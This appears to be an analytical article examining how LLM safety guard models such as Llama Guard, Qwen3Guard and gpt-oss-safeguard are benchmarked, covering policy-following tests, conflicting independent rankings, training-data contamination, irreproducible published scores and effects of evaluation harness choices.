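| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% changed to "safe" | 0% |

LPG therefore failed the kind of deletion test its developers had used against DynaGuard. Its 44.5% isn't directly comparable with DynaGuard's 36%, because the items were different. One possible cause is LPG's training data. When Li and colleagues paired an unsafe example with a list of rules, they always included the rule it violated, but when Meta trained Llama Guard, it sometimes left out the violated category.

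Replacing the rule changed far fewer verdicts than deleting it, about 13 compared with 81. This suggests that LPG's verdict depends much more on whether the list has a rule on the right subject than on what that rule permits. LPG also identified the governing rule's position correctly in 91% to 95% of cases. In the data-retention example, LPG would typically write "unsafe, policy 1" under the 90-day rule. If policy 1 were changed to allow 500 days, LPG would usually still write "unsafe", even though the firm would no longer be breaking the rule.

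This matters to operators who keep such citations as a record of why they blocked something. A correct citation shows that the model found the relevant rule, but not that it applied the rule. An operator who reviewed only true violations would see accurate citations next to correct verdicts and have no reason to suspect a problem.

However, the 7.1% may exaggerate the problem for ordinary policies. The permissive counterpart was the other rule in the same crossed group, and its wording is nearly the same, with the two limits swapped. A model could read such a rule and still fail to work out which limit applies. A plainer replacement, such as "The firm may keep customer data for as long as it likes", needs no lookup or comparison.

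An earlier test in the same paper used replacements closer to this. It paired each of 208 real scenarios with one rule that permitted the conduct and one that prohibited it. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the prohibited version as worse in 86.5% of pairs, although it had been at chance on the crossed set when it gave a one-word verdict. But with the same prompts and no examples, GPT-4o got 46% of the pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 26% and Claude Haiku 4.5 23%. A model can also pass this test by responding only to how strict a rule sounds, a flaw that the crossed design was meant to fix. The paper reports no result for LPG on this easier set, so we can't tell how much of LPG's failure comes from the difficulty of the comparison.

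Like Li and colleagues, the researchers had their own product to promote, but in this case their detector also failed the test. They report that its AUROC on the crossed set was between 0.50 and 0.54, depending on the underlying model, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as an attack on competitors.

### Do the results carry over to chat moderation?

The crossed set covers subjects such as data protection, health privacy and finance, where the verdict often depends on a number or an exemption, whereas in much of chat moderation most policies would give the same verdict. The problem appears when an operator departs from the usual view, for instance by allowing erotica on an adult fiction site or by forbidding friendly invitations to meet offline in a children's game. An operator would write a custom policy for exactly these cases.

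Some evidence suggests that guard models can at least partly follow changed rules. *SingGuard* tested this on 2,000 examples of images and text, using some rules that make harmless content count as unsafe and others that make harmful content count as safe. The guard model's slow mode beat a general-purpose model, but the same developers built both the guard model and the test.

An operator can run the replacement test on its own policy without special software. It could take 50 messages that the guard model flags under one rule, replace the rule with one that clearly permits them, and count how many verdicts change to "safe". The other rules must not forbid the same messages. With 50 messages, the margin of error is at most about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that usually follows the rule from one that rarely does. The operator should also run the reverse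 test, using harmless messages and a new rule that forbids them, because a model that outputs "safe" for any unfamiliar rule would pass the first test.

Researchers have found the same weakness in models that judge images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same images under different policies and gave credit only when a model handled the change of policy correctly. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, and the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.1. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* used one set of images with five policies, under which between 0% and 59% of the images count as unsafe. It found that existing guard models had overfitted to the policy they were trained on.

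## How do guard models compare in independent tests, and on new prompts?

Developers usually test their guard models on datasets and settings they chose themselves, so scores from two developers are hard to compare. Several teams have each made a fairer comparison by running many models on the same items, but their rankings still disagree, sometimes by a lot.

### GuardBench and a general-purpose rival

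The first large comparison was *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It tested 13 models, counting one model with two different policies as two, on 40 datasets. Of these datasets, 35 came from earlier research and five were new, including translations of English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. *GuardBench* excluded social media posts and any dataset whose safety labels came from automated tools.

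Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with no training as a guard, scored higher than the first Llama Guard on 22 of the 40 datasets. Bassani and Sanchez then replaced Mistral's policy with that of MD-Judge, a guard model built on the same Mistral base and trained on several safety datasets. The two policies have similar content but differ in wording and structure. The new policy raised Mistral's score on 36 of the 40 datasets, and Mistral then beat MD-Judge on 20 of them.

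On ToxicChat, the new policy raised Mistral's F1 from 0.415 to 0.671. MD-Judge scored 0.816, but its training data included ToxicChat's training set. A better-written policy therefore gave Mistral most of the benefit that MD-Judge got from special training, except where the test closely resembled MD-Judge's training data.

Special training can still help, particularly for small models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, based on Qwen3-0.6B. The original Qwen model, guided only by a prompt, missed 87% of the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0. The trained version missed 21%, although its prompt was also different. Specialised models also led GuardBench's public leaderboard when it opened in 2025. The top four Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86%, while the best models from NVIDIA and Meta scored between 76% and 82%,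 according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

GuardBench also shows that the choice of dataset can reverse a ranking. NVIDIA researchers had fine-tuned Llama Guard twice, once with a strict policy and once with a permissive one. The strict version had higher recall on all 19 datasets that contain only harmful prompts. On ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe, the permissive version had the higher F1, 0.678 compared with 0.577.

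### Three rankings from 2026

Three comparisons published in 2026 have several models in common. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 models on 79,331 items, 55% of them unsafe. *TRACE*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, tested 18 models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 models, including their own, on 44 datasets. The false positive rates in the table were calculated from the 14-model study's precision and recall.

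| Guard model | Recall, 14-model study | False positive rate, 14-model study | F1 on prompts, Wu and colleagues | Overall score, Oblakov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 84% | 46% | 88% | 0.72 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 31% | 86% | 0.71 |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% | 86% | 0.62 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 49% | 0.52 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 67% | 0.63 |
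| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 25% | 7% | 87% | Not tested |

Qwen3Guard and the Nemotron model do fairly well in all three tests, and ShieldGemma 2B does badly. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are much less consistent. It came 13th of 14 in one test, where it caught 25% of the unsafe items, and sixth of 18 in another, where its F1 of 87% means it caught at least 77%.

The labels explain much of this. About 85% of the items in the 14-model study, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments for language models to complete. The study labelled a fragment unsafe if Perspective scored it above 0.5 on any of seven qualities, such as insult or profanity. The test therefore mostly measures how closely a guard model's classifications match Perspective's on rude language. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded this dataset because its labels were generated automatically.

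gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had a recall of 20% on the RealToxicityPrompts items, but 81% on HarmBench and 83% on StrongREJECT, two smaller sets of plainly harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 was similarly uneven, catching 81% of the items about violence but only 12% of those labelled as profanity. The study suggests that such models rely on keywords and miss implicit harm. Llama Guard 4's low recall on profanity could have a simpler explanation, since none of its 14 categories covers swearing.

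The scores also depend on the 0.5 cut-off. At 0.7, only 24% of the items would count as unsafe, and Qwen3Guard's precision would fall from 69% to 34% even though its verdicts would be the same.

The test by Wu and colleagues has different weaknesses. Its harmful prompts come from S-Eval, a safety test set, and its safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so a guard model could score well partly by recognising the style of each source. Three large language models labelled the prompts by majority vote, so a guard model scores higher when it agrees with them.

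Rankings also depend on the kind of text. Wu and colleagues tested the guard models on the reasoning that some chatbots write before they answer, which can contain harmful detail even when the chatbot then refuses to answer. WildGuard's F1 fell from 86% on prompts to 60% on this reasoning, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's fell only from 87% to 80%.

### Misses traded for false alarms

The 14-model study ranks models by recall, and Qwen3Guard comes first because the study counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Scored this way, the model has a recall of 84% but flags 46% of the safe items. Counting the label as safe lowers its recall to 47%, which would put it tenth, and its false positive rate to about 7%.

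At that setting, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrongly flag about the same share of safe items, so their recall is easier to compare. Qwen3Guard still catches nearly twice as many unsafe items, 47% compared with 25%. Its lead on this dataset is real, but much smaller than the headline figures of 84% and 25% suggest. (The study's charts imply a false positive rate of about 20% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, but its precision, recall and accuracy all agree on 7%.)

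A program that flagged everything would have come first in this ranking. Its F1 would have been 71%, higher than eight of the 14 models. By accuracy, the Nemotron model comes first and Qwen3Guard fifth.

The study also concludes that larger models are not safer, because the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat models with 12 and 20 billion parameters. But those models come from different developers and apply different policies, so comparisons within one family are more informative. In the test by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard's F1 on prompts rose from 84% with 0.5 billion parameters to 91% with 8 billion, the highest in that test. Qwen3Guard scored 85% with 0.6 billion parameters and 88% with either 4 or 8 billion. Size seems to help a little within a family, though usually less than the choice of family does.

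### Who wrote the policy?

If a model needs a policy at run time, its score depends partly on the policy the tester writes, which may suit the dataset badly. The 14-model study tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with policies written for the study, so the model's low recall reflects those policies as well as the model itself. Mistral improved when given MD-Judge's policy, which suggests that the choice of policy could have a large effect.

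Artificial Analysis tested guard models on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest (1,699), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450), and publishes the full text of its policies. It ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, some of whose models were tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. Its headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets, so one XSTest prompt counts about as much as 11 ToxicChat prompts.

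Models with built-in rules, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, ran with their normal templates. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, a criterion for Granite Guardian and a guideline for ShieldGemma, each to suit the model's format. The three texts don't forbid the same things:

| Content | gpt-oss-safeguard | Granite Guardian | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to jailbreak a chatbot | Not mentioned | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
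| Sexual exploitation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| A romance scene between consenting adults | Explicitly allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Jailbreaks make up about a quarter of ToxicChat's toxic prompts. If gpt-oss-safeguard followed its policy perfectly and let all of them through, its recall on ToxicChat would be about 0.75 and its F1 at most 0.86. The real effect is probably smaller, since many jailbreaks also contain a request that another rule forbids. Granite Guardian doesn't have this problem because its criterion mentions jailbreaks.

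Artificial Analysis also tested the general-purpose gpt-oss models, with a short instruction and no list of harms. The instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard were different, so comparing its results with theirs doesn't isolate the effect of its special training. Giving them all the same policy would be a better test.

Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard model is best, because some catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones. It measured speed separately by sending 450 of the prompts one at a time. Artificial Analysis ran most models on its own servers but could reach OpenAI's moderation service only over the internet, so that service's time isn't directly comparable with the others.

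### How one group of datasets can decide a ranking

Oblakov and colleagues sorted their 44 datasets into 19 groups. They scored each dataset by combining recall with the share of safe items that the model did not flag, or by recall alone if the dataset had no safe items. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 19 group scores (the 19th root of their product), so one very low group score can lower it a lot.

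Three of the groups came from the developers' own data, which they had also used while building their model. The table covers the seven models for which the paper gives every group score. It shows their overall scores, their scores without those three groups, and recalculated scores that leave out only RTP-LX, a public group.

| Guard model | All 19 groups | Without the developers' own three | Without RTP-LX | Median time per item |
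|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.834 | 72 ms |
| SingGuard 2B | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.779 | 53 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.778 | 14 ms |
| Shieldstral 3B | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.800 | 15 ms |
| OpenGuardrails 15B | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.763 | 63 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.807 | 153 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 0.720 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 17 ms |

Excluding the developers' own data drops their model from third place to fifth, as the paper acknowledges. Leaving out RTP-LX changes the order more, moving Qwen3Guard 8B from sixth to second and HiveTraceGuard-Pro down to sixth of the seven.

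RTP-LX is a weak basis for such a large effect. It consists of prompts and responses in several languages, and most guard models flag nearly everything in parts of it. On the Russian responses, the median model flagged 90.5% of the safe items. The English responses include only 26 safe items, so a few verdicts can change a model's score for that group.

YuFeng-XGuard 8B comes first in all three columns, so its lead is fairly secure on these datasets. The ranking below it is much less certain. Oblakov and colleagues warn that the 0.001 gap between their model and Shieldstral is far smaller than the variation they saw when they retrained their own model.

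HiveTraceGuard-Pro flags more items than most of the 35 models. Across all the items, it missed 16% of the unsafe ones (eight models missed fewer) and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones (25 models wrongly flagged fewer). Its main advantage is speed. It took 14 milliseconds per item, about a tenth as long as Qwen3Guard 8B, but 33 milliseconds with different server settings.

A model can also rank first on one dataset and last on another. In the same team's smaller comparison of five guard models, Llama Guard 3 8B had the best F1 on the OpenAI moderation set (79.0%) and the worst on ToxicChat (29.9%).

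### When test prompts turn up in the training data

A guard model may do well on a public dataset because it was trained on that dataset, even if its developers had no intention to cheat. Many datasets include a training split that developers are meant to use, as MD-Judge's developers did with ToxicChat. Developers also combine many public collections, which often share prompts. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data contain 464,092 examples with 19,551 source tags, far too many to check by hand.

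Oblakov and colleagues searched these data for their test items, using exact matches and shared runs of words. In a simplified example of the second method, with runs of three words, the prompt "how can I get my old phone unlocked today" contains seven runs, from "how can I" to "phone unlocked today". A training text that is identical except for a missing last word contains six of the seven, or 86%. One that has "tablet" instead of "phone" contains four, or 57%. A search that counts anything above 70% as a copy would find the first text but miss the second, and it would also miss a translation of the prompt.

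| Test set | Share of items found in the training data | Effect of removing overlapping items |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | 27.1% | Recall changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 stays at 0.823 without exact copies; 0.809 without looser matches |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by about 0.017 |

The developers had tried to keep Aegis 2.0 and three other sets out of the training data. The step that produced most of the data removed only exact copies of at least 40 characters, because a stricter rule had also deleted many useful harmless examples. The audit still found 176 of the 1,964 Aegis test prompts word for word in the training data, excluding matches with no real content.

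These percentages are minimums because the search can't find translated copies. It found only 0.07% of the English prompt-injection set, but that set is a translation of the Russian one, so the model's training data included many of the same requests in Russian.

Removing the copies made little difference to most scores, so there is no sign that memorised answers inflated them much. The Russian prompt-injection result is less informative because the model caught all but four of the 4,417 attacks, leaving almost no room for change. Rescoring also doesn't undo whatever the model learned from the copies about similar prompts.

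Oblakov and colleagues also flagged NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 because its training data come partly from Aegis 2.0 and overlap with the test data. It had the highest F1 on the Aegis prompts, 0.87, but four other models scored 0.86, so any advantage from the overlap was too small to put it clearly ahead. The researchers could audit only their own training data, so the other models may have had a similar advantage.

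### The fall of 57 points

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, and reports a much larger drop. Qwen3Guard 8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones (49 of 145). With so few new prompts, the second score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance can't explain the 57.2-point drop.

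Young argues that the result may reflect contamination, meaning that the public prompts were in the training data. But accuracy on the two sets isn't directly comparable, because it counts safe and unsafe prompts together, and about 38% of the public prompts are safe, compared with 7% of the new ones. A model that rarely flags anything will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both.

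The published totals are detailed enough to separate recall from this effect. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the ten new safe prompts.

| Guard model | Fall in accuracy | Recall on public harmful prompts | Recall on new harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
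| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points almost entirely because the mix of prompts was different. It caught about the same low share of harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, with its recall dropping by at least 53 points. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest fall in accuracy, but it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young suggests that it may be a better choice against new attacks, based on a lead over Granite Guardian 3.3 that is within the margin of error.

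### Copied, harder, or labelled by another policy?

Young did not search any training data for the public prompts, and acknowledges that contamination remains unproven. The new prompts may instead have been harder, because Young wrote them to be less obvious than the public ones, which tend to be explicit requests for something harmful.

The labels may also follow a different policy from Qwen3Guard's. One of the new prompts asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks a shop for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. The published counts imply that both are labelled as prompts to refuse. A shop might want its assistant to refuse the refund, but the request breaks no rule in an ordinary safety taxonomy, and a safety leaflet would answer the question about chemicals. Young's annotators mostly agreed on the labels, but annotators could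 agree on labels that don't match any guard model's rules.

The other models' results support this explanation. The chemicals question is one of ten borderline prompts, and 89% of all the models' verdicts on those ten counted as errors. When models from several developers nearly all disagree with a label, the label should be rechecked. It is also unclear how Young's software counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, which is meant for this kind of prompt.

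A guard model can score much worse on a new test set even when items from the older sets weren't copied into its training data. Oblakov and colleagues kept one Russian test set aside until their model was final. The model caught 91% of its 156 harmful requests, no worse than on the older sets. But it wrongly flagged 40 of 71 safe chatbot replies (56%), compared with 4% on the Russian set used during development. The audit found almost nothing from that older set in the training data except greetings and filler text, so copying can't explain the difference. The developers suspect the style of the new replies, many of which continue a role-play. They also repeatedly used the older set to choose between versions of the model, which may have raised the model's scores on it.

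Different policies and harder prompts therefore seem at least as likely as contamination to explain most of Qwen3Guard's fall. Four checks could help to separate the explanations:

| Check | If the model had seen the public prompts | If the new prompts are harder | If the labels follow another policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write fresh prompts in the same style and under the same rules as the public ones | Recall falls on the fresh prompts | Little change | Little change |
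| Relabel the new prompts under the guard model's own policy, without seeing its verdicts | The fall remains | The fall remains | The fall shrinks |
| Test a guard model trained before the public prompts appeared | Little or no fall | A similar fall | A similar fall |
| Find copied public prompts in the training data and score the rest separately | Recall is lower on the rest | Little change | Little change |

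The first check is the most practical for outsiders because it needs no access to the training data. If recall is near 90%, about 400 fresh harmful prompts would give a margin of error of 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a fall similar in size to the one Young reports. The relabelling would need only the existing 145 prompts and a few people who know the model's policy.

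## Can other people reproduce the published scores?

In *Replicating AUPRC of 0.624 in ToxiChat*, a thread on the first Llama Guard's Hugging Face page, the user jaimebellver asked how Meta had obtained the model's AUPRC of about 0.62 on ToxicChat. The user wanted to know which prompt Meta used, whether it preprocessed the data, how it turned the words "safe" and "unsafe" into probabilities, and which thresholds it used to compute the AUPRC. Two other users replied that they were stuck too, and the thread has no further replies.

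Reproducing the score doesn't require a threshold, because AUPRC covers all of them. Inan and colleagues answer the other questions only in part. They write that the input contained ToxicChat's taxonomy with a brief description, and that the score comes from the probability of the first token. They do not print the taxonomy text, name the dataset version or say whether they tested on all 10,000 or so prompts or only on the test half. They more likely used the test half, because the same score of 0.626 appears in their experiment with ToxicChat's training data. Outsiders have also looked for details of Meta's other tests. Ecosyste.ms, which indexes public code repositories, lists an open issue in Llama Guard's repository about the benchmark data for Prompt Guard, a different Meta model.

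Two teams that had developed competing detectors reran Llama Guard on ToxicChat in 2024. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reported a score close to Meta's, and *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearly higher one.

| Test | Rules in the input | Score used to rank prompts | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | ToxicChat's taxonomy, briefly described | Probability of the first token | 0.626 |
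| Xie and colleagues | Not specified | Probability of "unsafe" | 0.635 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama Guard's default instructions | Logit of "unsafe" minus logit of "safe" | 0.701 |

Xie and colleagues' result makes Meta's number credible but doesn't reproduce it exactly. The same weights on the same prompts should give almost identical scores, so even a gap of 0.009 suggests that some part of the set-up differed.

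The model's scores or the labels must have differed between the two reruns, because how each team calculated the area under the curve can't fully explain the gap. Using Llama Guard's own verdicts, Xie and colleagues measured a precision of 0.744 and a recall of 0.396, so it caught 39.6% of the toxic prompts. If toxic prompts were about as common in their test set as in the one Hu and colleagues used (362 out of 5,083), the false positive rate was about 1%. At the same false positive rate, Llama Guard caught 49.7% of the toxic prompts in Hu and colleagues' test.

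The taxonomy's wording and the dataset version are both possible causes. Xie and colleagues used ToxicChat-1123, and there is a later release called toxicchat0124. If the numbers in these names are dates, Meta's paper of December 7, 2023 can't have used the later release. Someone with the model's weights could test most of the explanations with little compute, because a single run with saved logits is enough to try every scoring formula, AUPRC tool and set of labels. Only testing the taxonomy's wording would require new runs, and Meta has not published the wording it used.

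The uncertainty matters because other researchers use Llama Guard as a baseline. The detector in *GradSafe* had an AUPRC of 0.755, which is 0.120 above the Llama Guard score in the same paper but only 0.054 above the one Hu and colleagues got when they reran Llama Guard. Researchers can limit the problem by reusing an earlier paper's test set and metrics, as *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) did with those from *GradSafe*.

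### Three tables of F1 scores on ToxicChat

Published F1 scores for newer guard models disagree far more. The table shows F1 on ToxicChat, multiplied by 100, from three papers.

| Guard model | Qwen Team, 2025 | Wang and Li, 2025 | Oblakov and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 53.8 | 29.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 51.3 | 26 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 70.8 | 43.5 |
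| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.9 strict, 82.8 loose | 68.9 strict, 82.8 loose | 58 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 65.1 strict, 77.7 loose | 65.1 strict, 77.7 loose | 54.9 |
| OpenGuardrails | Not tested | 79.1 | 56 |

The first two columns are almost certainly one set of measurements, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Wang and Li say they followed Qwen3Guard's methodology. Their table of English prompt results has 13 rows for other developers' models and six datasets, and all 78 scores match Qwen Team's exactly. Only the OpenGuardrails row is new. Qwen Team's table doesn't mark which competitors' scores the team measured itself, so some may be even older.

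Copying scores is common. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models with public weights. Twenty-two copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the other models under a single set-up. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a model is no longer available, but readers need to know which scores were copied.

Oblakov and colleagues reran every model themselves, and all the scores in the table fell. One difference is that they used the full test half of ToxicChat, which has 5,083 prompts. Qwen Team says it generally followed the settings of the WildGuard paper, and other work on guard models uses a smaller set. *GuardReasoner* (2025), for instance, lists 2,853 ToxicChat prompts, about half of the 5,634 that people labelled by hand, so its set is probably the hand-labelled part of the test half. The smaller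 set leaves out about 2,230 prompts that an automatic filter had marked as harmless, and leaving them out raises F1.

If Qwen Team used the smaller set, this could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. For Llama Guard 3 to score 53.8 on the smaller set and 29.9 on the full one with the same verdicts, it would have to flag at least 18% of the omitted prompts, and flag them more often than the safe prompts that remain. That is very unlikely, because Perspective scored the omitted prompts as almost free of toxicity.

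For Qwen3Guard 8B, recall rules this explanation out more directly, because removing safe prompts from a test doesn't change recall. Oblakov and colleagues also publish a ToxicChat score that combines recall with the share of safe prompts the model lets through. Together, this score and F1 imply that the model caught about 55% of the toxic prompts in their rerun and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the safe ones. But the developers' F1 of 82.8 in loose mode requires a recall of at least 71%, and recall in strict mode can't be lower. The same calculations for OpenGuardrails give a recall of about 44% in the rerun and at least 65% in its developers' test.

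In the rerun, the models missed many more of the prompts labelled toxic, and the published details don't explain why. Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low score may reflect the benchmark or the adapter, the code that formats the input for each model. Scores fell for models from several developers, so a shared cause, such as different labels or a fault in how the harness loads the text, seems more likely than a separate mistake in each adapter. Comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt would probably identify the cause, but the rerun's evaluation code is not public.

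The first Llama Guard has a similar unexplained gap. Xie and colleagues measured an F1 of 51.7%, while Choi and colleagues report 61.6% on the hand-labelled part of the test half. With Xie and colleagues' recall of 0.396, F1 could not exceed 57% even with no false alarms, so the smaller test set can't account for this difference either.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an automatic check for such cases. It flags a model's score on a benchmark when two parties' results differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, and shows the differences in set-up next to the scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold is 5 points, and the check would flag every rerun in the table.

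### What goes into the model

Researchers running a guard model have to decide what rules to give it, and the wording can change scores a lot, as Bassani and Sanchez found with Mistral-7B. The order of the text can matter too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that placing the instruction before or after the input changed accuracy by up to 0.47 on single-sentence classification tasks, more than any change of model in the same study.

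Researchers who try to reproduce a score also have to decide what counts as unsafe. Of the 362 toxic prompts in the ToxicChat test set that Hu and colleagues used, 91 are jailbreaks. Suppose a guard model catches 80% of the other toxic prompts and 30% of the jailbreaks, and wrongly flags 1% of the safe prompts. Its F1 is 0.75 if the jailbreaks count as toxic and 0.81 if the researchers leave them out. A paper could report either number as "F1 on ToxicChat".

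Most guard models have separate input slots for the user's prompt and the chatbot's response. The test cases in Sadhu and colleagues' audit describe what a firm did, and a tester could put them in either slot. Sadhu and colleagues found that they had used the weaker slot for three guard models in an earlier draft. The table shows how much the choice of slot changed AUROC, which measures how reliably violations score higher than compliant cases.

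| Guard model | Case in the prompt slot | Case in the response slot |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.785 | 0.875 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.689 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.885 | 0.908 |

The corrected tables report each guard model's score from the slot where it did better. This slightly favors the guard models, because an operator would have to choose a slot before seeing the results, but it avoids making the researchers' own detector look better than it is.

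The researchers seem to have left one old score uncorrected. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that their detector, with an AUROC of 0.783 when calibrated on other kinds of data, beats the deployed guard models, citing Llama Guard 3's prompt-slot score of 0.689. With the case in the response slot, both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard score well above 0.783.

In their response tests, Oblakov and colleagues also gave HiveTraceGuard-Pro each chatbot reply as if a user had written it, after an empty user message and without the original question. Anyone who puts the reply in its usual place is therefore testing a different set-up. When the developers tried the usual arrangement on one dataset, Aegis 2.0, macro F1 changed only from 0.807 to 0.799, but they did not repeat the check on the other response datasets. They describe the unusual arrangement in detail and print code for it, so others can at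 least copy it.

### How the harness reads the answer

Most published tests describe the unsafe score in a sentence or less, and the formulas differ. Xie and colleagues used the raw probability of "unsafe". Hu and colleagues used the difference between two logits, which ranks items in the same order as the renormalised probability. *TWGuard* (2026), about a guard model for Taiwanese Mandarin, uses the probability of the word the model produced if that word is "unsafe", and 1 minus that probability if it is "safe".

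This last formula can put items in the wrong order when other tokens have some of the probability:

| Item | Probability of "unsafe" | Probability of "safe" | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | Unsafe | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | Safe | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 |

Item B ranks above item A, although the model classified A as unsafe and B as safe. This should rarely happen with a well-trained guard model, because it assigns so little probability to other tokens. This misranking could matter more for a general-purpose model or one given an unfamiliar template.

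Reading the probability at the wrong position can distort scores much more. Llama Guard 3 begins its output with line breaks, so a harness written for the first Llama Guard would read the probability of "unsafe" where the model outputs a line break. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of such mismatches on a different task, multiple-choice questions. For one Qwen model, the best and worst combinations of template and scoring position were 56.1 percentage points apart, and even the three compatible combinations differed by 2 points. In a related comparison, switching between scoring the generated answer and scoring the probabilities changed the result by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 for Mistral-7B. A harness that suits one model can give misleading results for another.

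Numerical precision can also affect AUPRC. Two items with logit differences of 7 and 9 have unsafe scores of 0.9991 and 0.9999, but bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, rounds both to 1. Every item with a logit difference above about 6.2 would then be tied for the highest score, and AUPRC tools differ in how they handle ties. A harness can avoid this by ranking items by logit difference or by calculating the probabilities in a more precise format.

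Some outputs contain no readable verdict. When Inan and colleagues tested the ordinary Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat, it produced only malformed answers, and they set its AUPRC to zero. Xie and colleagues used a three-sentence prompt with the chat version of the same model and got usable verdicts, with an F1 of 0.373. The zero is therefore a poor measure of Llama 2's ability to recognise toxic prompts.

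Oblakov and colleagues left unreadable outputs out of the calculation. They point out that this never gives a lower score than counting those outputs as errors. In the worst case, one model produced no usable verdict for 421 of 1,709 items. If it had classified 90% of the other items correctly, its accuracy would be 90% by their method and 68% if the missing verdicts counted as errors.

The rule for missing results can determine a ranking. WildGuard has no score on one of the 44 datasets in that study. The developers left that dataset out and gave WildGuard an overall score of 0.62. The overall score is a geometric mean, so entering a zero for the missing result would have made it zero.

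The threshold matters just as much when a paper reports F1. Xie and colleagues counted any severity above zero from Azure's moderation service as unsafe, while Inan and colleagues tried six cut-offs and kept the best. The F1 scores that two papers report for "Azure" can therefore come from different filters.

### One model in two harnesses

The clearest example of a harness changing a score comes from HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers, who ran their own model through two harnesses. On a set of 945 Russian responses, its F1 was 0.756 in the harness they used to compare guard models and 0.671 in their internal one. The published rates are detailed enough to recover the counts:

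| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught, out of 61 | 51 | 50 |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged, out of 884 | 23 | 38 |
| Precision | 0.689 | 0.568 |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 94.8% |

The developers attribute the fall in precision mainly to the 15 extra false alarms. Those alone would lower F1 to 0.68, and the one extra miss accounts for the rest of the drop in F1. F1 is so sensitive here because only 61 of the responses are harmful. The 16 changed verdicts, less than 2% of the set, lowered F1 by 8.5 points but accuracy by less than 2 points.

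On altered versions of the Russian prompts, the two harnesses had nearly the same F1 scores, 0.853 and 0.852. The internal harness produced 25 more false alarms and 15 fewer misses, but their effects on F1 nearly cancelled out. Two harnesses can therefore have matching F1 scores while giving different verdicts.

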